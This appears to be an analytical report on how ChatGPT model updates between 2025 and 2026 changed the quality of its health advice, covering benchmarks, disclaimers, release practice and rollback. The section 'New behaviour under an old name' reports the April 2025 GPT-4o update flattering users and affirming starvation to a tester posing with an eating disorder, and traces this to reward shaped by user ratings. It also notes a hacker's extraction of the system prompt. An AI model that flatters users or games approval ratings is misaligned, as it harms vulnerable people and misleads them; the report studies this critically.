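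ChatGPT's free users had four default models between March and October 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May, GPT-5.6 Luna followed in August, and GPT-6 Luna arrived on 8 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Paying users moved to GPT-6.2 in late November. Schock (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* that free users would not get it for now, so GPT-6 Luna remained their default.

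### How much the May 2026 switch changed

When GPT-5.5 Instant arrived, paying subscribers could keep using GPT-5.3 Instant for another three months, according to NDTV, but free users could not.

OpenAI's own measurements of this switch range from no change to a large drop in errors. The largest was a 71% fall over two months in health responses with a flagged factuality issue. OpenAI said that health traffic amounts to billions of messages a week, but did not publish the share of responses its monitors flagged. For every billion messages, a 71% fall would cut flagged messages from 20 million to 5.8 million if the monitors had initially flagged 2%, or from one million to 290,000 if they had flagged 0.1%. The percentage also doesn't show whether the remaining errors are millions of unrelated mistakes or a few mistakes about common drugs, repeated to everyone who asks.

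The two months ended in mid-June, so they include weeks before and after the switch. The new model probably caused much of the fall, but a change in what people asked could also have contributed, because OpenAI compared two periods rather than giving both models the same questions.

The physician panel's ratings are less open to that objection, because the panel compared answers to a chosen set of conversations. It reviewed 3,500 responses and found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs less often than older models did, and that it more often asked for missing information and considered what care was available locally.

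The gains look smaller on HealthBench, the OpenAI test that Agnoli's team used to audit Google's AI Overviews. HealthBench Hard contains the hardest questions, Consensus uses only grading criteria that several physicians agreed on, and Professional covers questions from clinicians. The table combines scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the August models.

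| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 49.6 | 21.6 | 95.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 50.6 | 23.3 | 94.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to hit a marking point. On the Hard set it adds 3.92 points for every 500 characters by which the average answer falls short of 2,000, and subtracts as much for every 500 above. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 21.3 with an average of 1,794 characters, so its adjusted score is

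21.3 + 3.92 × (2,000 − 1,794) ÷ 500 ≈ 22.9

GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on the Hard and Professional sets, so much of the gain in May only made up for that loss. On the Hard set, GPT-5.5 Instant still scored slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant, but the gap could be noise. OpenAI recalculated the older scores with a newer method, so it may not have seen the decline when it released GPT-5.3 Instant. Anyone who compares GPT-5.5 Instant only with GPT-5.3 Instant could also miss it.

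An average score also doesn't show how many individual answers have changed. Suppose two versions of a model each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. Both may fail on the same 50, or the newer one may have fixed those 50 and failed on 50 others. The score is the same either way, but in the second case people who ask the newly failed questions get bad advice where they used to get good advice. An update to Amazon's speech system replaced old errors with new ones in this way among the errors it shared with competitors.

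An update can also improve one kind of answer and worsen another. In August, OpenAI reported that responses to financial, medical and legal questions contained factual errors 62% less often with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less often with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for Plus and Pro subscribers. But Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. That is a sensible reason if the trials were large, since few conversations concern self-harm, but the safety report does not give their size.

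According to Schock, GPT-6.2 made far fewer errors than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had previously reported a mistake, but about as many on difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

### New behaviour under an old name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, without changing its name. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which somebody pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry. ChatGPT supplied them, including the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". The example shows how changing a model's personality can change its health advice, though one reply is not enough to estimate an error rate.

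OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's replies on several measures, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Other changes in the update may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

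OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. In a trial, a small group of users liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

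By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew that the model was flattering users too much. Late that night it rewrote the model's standing instructions, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the restoration, and suggested that the earlier wording had caused the flattery. But that wording may have been OpenAI's emergency fix from Sunday night.

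GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year without changing its name, and newer models also change under a fixed name. *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context* (Moon, 2026) reported an upgrade to GPT-5.5 Instant in June, seven weeks after its release. In August, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once, one for ordinary chats and an older one for coding and office work. Readers of a study that tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore can't tell which version it used unless the study also gives the date and the product.

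A change in settings can also affect health answers, even when the model stays the same. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching Plus and Pro users to slower, more careful reasoning, except for safety reasons. Someone with a complicated question about drug interactions might then have received a quicker, less careful answer.

### Fewer disclaimers and more definite advice

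Chatbots have also become steadily less likely to include disclaimers in their health answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it explicitly said that the model is not a medical professional and cannot replace one. The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

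This trend is real but less smooth than it looks from the four numbers. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of those about medicines. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash used them in 57.2% of its answers. If the average for that year gives equal weight to each of the nine models, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most models had nearly stopped using disclaimers by then.

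Disclaimers became less common even between versions of one model. When Sharma and her colleagues asked GPT-4o to interpret mammograms, 11.7% of the answers from the May 2024 version included a disclaimer, compared with 1.7% from the August version and none from the November version.

The study did not count advice to see a doctor, which is probably more useful to a patient than being told that the chatbot is an AI. It also tested the models through their programming interface (API), and the ChatGPT website adds its own instructions, which could have changed the results there. The study did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. The disappearance of disclaimers is therefore weak evidence of harm, though it is good evidence that a feature of health answers can vanish from several companies' models in about two years.

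Models have also become more willing to give a definite recommendation. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared models' advice with all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening, preventive drugs and counselling. In a typical question, a 70-year-old former smoker asked whether to have a scan for a swollen artery in the abdomen. The researchers tested 28 models in 2025 and ten in 2026, including three from the first round.

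| Model | Agreement in 2025 | Agreement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| Best model in each round | 66.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash, preview) | 87.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The three models tested in both rounds barely changed, so the improvement came from new models. In 2026, GPT-5.5 agreed with the panel 81.3% of the time, about 21 percentage points more than GPT-4.1. If a million people each asked one question, spread evenly over these topics, moving them from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 would bring roughly 210,000 more answers into line with official guidance. Free ChatGPT users can't choose when to switch, but a hospital that builds a tool on a specific version such as GPT-4.1 can, at least until the company withdraws that version.

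Most disagreements arose because a model did not give a clear answer. In 2025, 98% of responses contained hedging or a suggestion to look for more information, compared with about 85% in 2026. For tests and treatments that the panel rejects, the models' agreement with the panel rose from 62% to 83%. Where the panel considers the evidence insufficient, agreement was only 41% in 2026. The 2026 round mostly included strong models, so these averages exaggerate the progress of models in general.

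A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each answer agreed with the panel. It gave nearly the same verdicts on a second run, but it could have made the same mistakes both times. No human checked the verdicts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, although a rise of about 20 points is too large to dismiss.

More definite advice is better when it is right. It probably also makes people more likely to act without asking anyone else, so any remaining errors could do more damage. Johnson and Gaissmaier did not test this, because their users were simulated.

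### When an official page changes

Agreement with official guidance is a good measure only while the guidance is sound. In November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* gives both versions. The old page said that researchers had found no link between any vaccine ingredient and autism. The new one falsely states that "'Vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim". The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people. CDC officials told CBS that political appointees had ordered the change without consulting the agency's specialists, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, later said he had ordered it himself.

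A chatbot that answers from its training alone will not reflect an edit like this until its developer trains it on newer text, which can take months. One that searches the web can read the new page within hours, but its answer to a parent is hard to predict, partly because the page contradicts itself. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk, because of an agreement between Kennedy and Senator Bill Cassidy. Search systems often pass a model short passages instead of whole pages, so one chatbot might receive the true heading and another the false text below it. Other government pages on vaccines and autism had not changed by that afternoon.

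The invented eye disease bixonimania shows that chatbots can pick up a falsehood from new pages within weeks. But models had no accurate pages about bixonimania to learn from, and they have thousands about vaccines and autism, so the CDC's edit should influence most of them less. It could have more influence on a chatbot whose developer has told it to trust official health agencies above other sources, which is normally a sensible instruction.

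A changed source can also cause errors in several companies' chatbots at once. If ChatGPT and Gemini both rely on the edited CDC page, a user who checks one against the other may get the same wrong answer twice, much as the radiology models' errors became more alike when the models shared reference passages.

Researchers could isolate the edit's effect better by giving the same model either the archived page or the new one. Comparing a chatbot's answers from before and after the edit would also pick up the effect of the hundreds of news articles about the page that appeared in the same week. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would show how the model answers without either page.

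People who are unsure about vaccines are probably the most likely to act on a changed answer. In an April 2025 poll reported in KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025), 63% of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Fewer than 5% said it was definitely true, and most said it was "probably true" or "probably false". Parents who believed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip a child's vaccination. This does not prove that the beliefs caused the delays, since parents who already distrust vaccines may be more likely to believe such claims. KFF also found a surge of social media reactions after the CDC website change, but it did not measure vaccination rates.

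### What people do after a change

OpenAI's evaluations, the disclaimer study and the preventive-care study measured only the models' answers, so they do not show whether an update changed how many people sought care or took a medicine.

In principle, researchers could use an update's release date for an interrupted time series, as with the White House briefing on paracetamol, but they would need to know which conditions to examine. Suppose a country has a million emergency visits a week, give or take about 20,000. If an update leads to 10,000 extra visits in a week, the total will look ordinary. But if all 10,000 are for headaches, and hospitals usually see 30,000 headache patients a week with a variation of about 900, the rise is 11 times the normal variation. Researchers would easily find it if they knew the update had changed the advice about headaches.

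Outages and bans could help researchers measure the effect of having ChatGPT at all, but not the effect of a wrong answer or a new version. When ChatGPT stops working, some people who would have asked it will search the web, open Gemini, call a doctor or wait, which could change the number of clinic visits during those hours. Most outages are short, so many people just ask their question later. A national ban lasts longer. Researchers could compare Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, with neighbouring countries. But far fewer people used chatbots for health then, and determined users could get around the block, so finding no effect in 2023 would be weak evidence about 2026.

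OpenAI already runs the best experiment for studying an update. Before a release, it gives the new model to a small number of users and compares them with people who still have the old one. If it assigns users at random, news and the seasons affect both groups equally, which removes the main weakness of the pill and paracetamol studies. But the outcomes it described in 2025 were thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These show whether people like a model, and that was a poor guide to clinicians' ratings in Google's trial of appointment preparation.

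OpenAI could also ask both groups a week later whether they had seen a doctor. Suppose 10% of people with the old model had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10.5%, the company would need about 58,000 replies from each group. Those 116,000 people would be fewer than one in 2,000 of those who ask ChatGPT a health question each week. Detecting rare harms would require far larger groups, and people who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't, but the company could still learn whether a new model leads noticeably more people to see a doctor.

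### Testing, staging and undoing an update

Releasing an update in stages limits how many people receive a new error before someone finds it. Suppose an update introduces dangerous advice that reaches one health user in 10,000 each week, and one in a hundred of those who receive it reports it. With 300 million weekly health users, a full release exposes 30,000 people in a week and produces 300 reports, while a trial with 1% of users exposes 300 people and produces three reports. The trial protects nearly everyone else, but only if the company notices a pattern in three reports among thousands of unrelated complaints. The company would do better to search the trial's answers for errors than to wait for reports.

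A slower release gives a company more time to find faults before an update reaches everyone. In October 2026 OpenAI began giving GPT-6 to paying users one day before free users. A one-day gap would have been too short to catch the fault in the new GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI took until the fourth day to conclude that the model was faulty, even though its flattery was obvious to many people. Slower stages would also spread out the demand that correct new advice can create. If an update would prompt 300,000 test bookings at once, releasing it in ten equal weekly stages would spread them out to about 30,000 a week.

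A developer can restore an earlier version of a model very quickly. OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o within about five days of its release, while the NHS was still reviewing patients more than a year after TPP had corrected the heart-risk calculator. But people noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversation. A slightly wrong blood-test threshold would be harder to notice and might last through several updates. Restoring the old model does not help people who have already acted on the advice. OpenAI could search saved conversations for a faulty answer, but a conversation does not show whether the user followed the advice.

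A company can go back only to a model it has kept running. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) gives 23 December 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-5.6. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that users complained its replacement was worse, but their preference is not evidence about medical accuracy. Once a model is retired, nobody still gets its advice, so researchers lose a possible comparison group. Johnson and Gaissmaier also could not repeat some of their 2025 tests because companies had withdrawn the models.

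After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its public release notes now give dates that researchers can use, but they are less helpful about what changed. The October entry for GPT-6 describes interactive charts and calculators but does not mention health advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report from the same day, does have separate sections on health tests. Researchers studying behaviour would benefit most from an added list of common health questions to which the new model gives a different recommendation. A company's log cannot record a change like the CDC's, because such a change happens outside the company's own system.

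Regulators are stricter about updates to medical software. In the United States, the FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one and what risks it could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again each time. General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside this system because the FDA doesn't regulate them as medical devices.

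Applying the same idea to ChatGPT would mean deciding how large a loss in one area is acceptable in return for a gain in another. A rule that no health score may fall would have blocked GPT-5.3 Instant in March, at least on OpenAI's recalculated figures. It would also have blocked GPT-5.6 Sol in August because of its lower score on the self-harm test, leaving people with a model that made factual errors about three times as often as Sol on financial, medical and legal questions. A better plan would set separate limits for the most dangerous errors, such as failing to send someone with a stroke to hospital, and allow small losses elsewhere.

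Neither kind of rule would catch an edited web page, because no release takes place. To detect the effects of such edits, a company could ask its live chatbot the same few thousand health questions every day, with web search on, and have a physician review any recommendation that changes.
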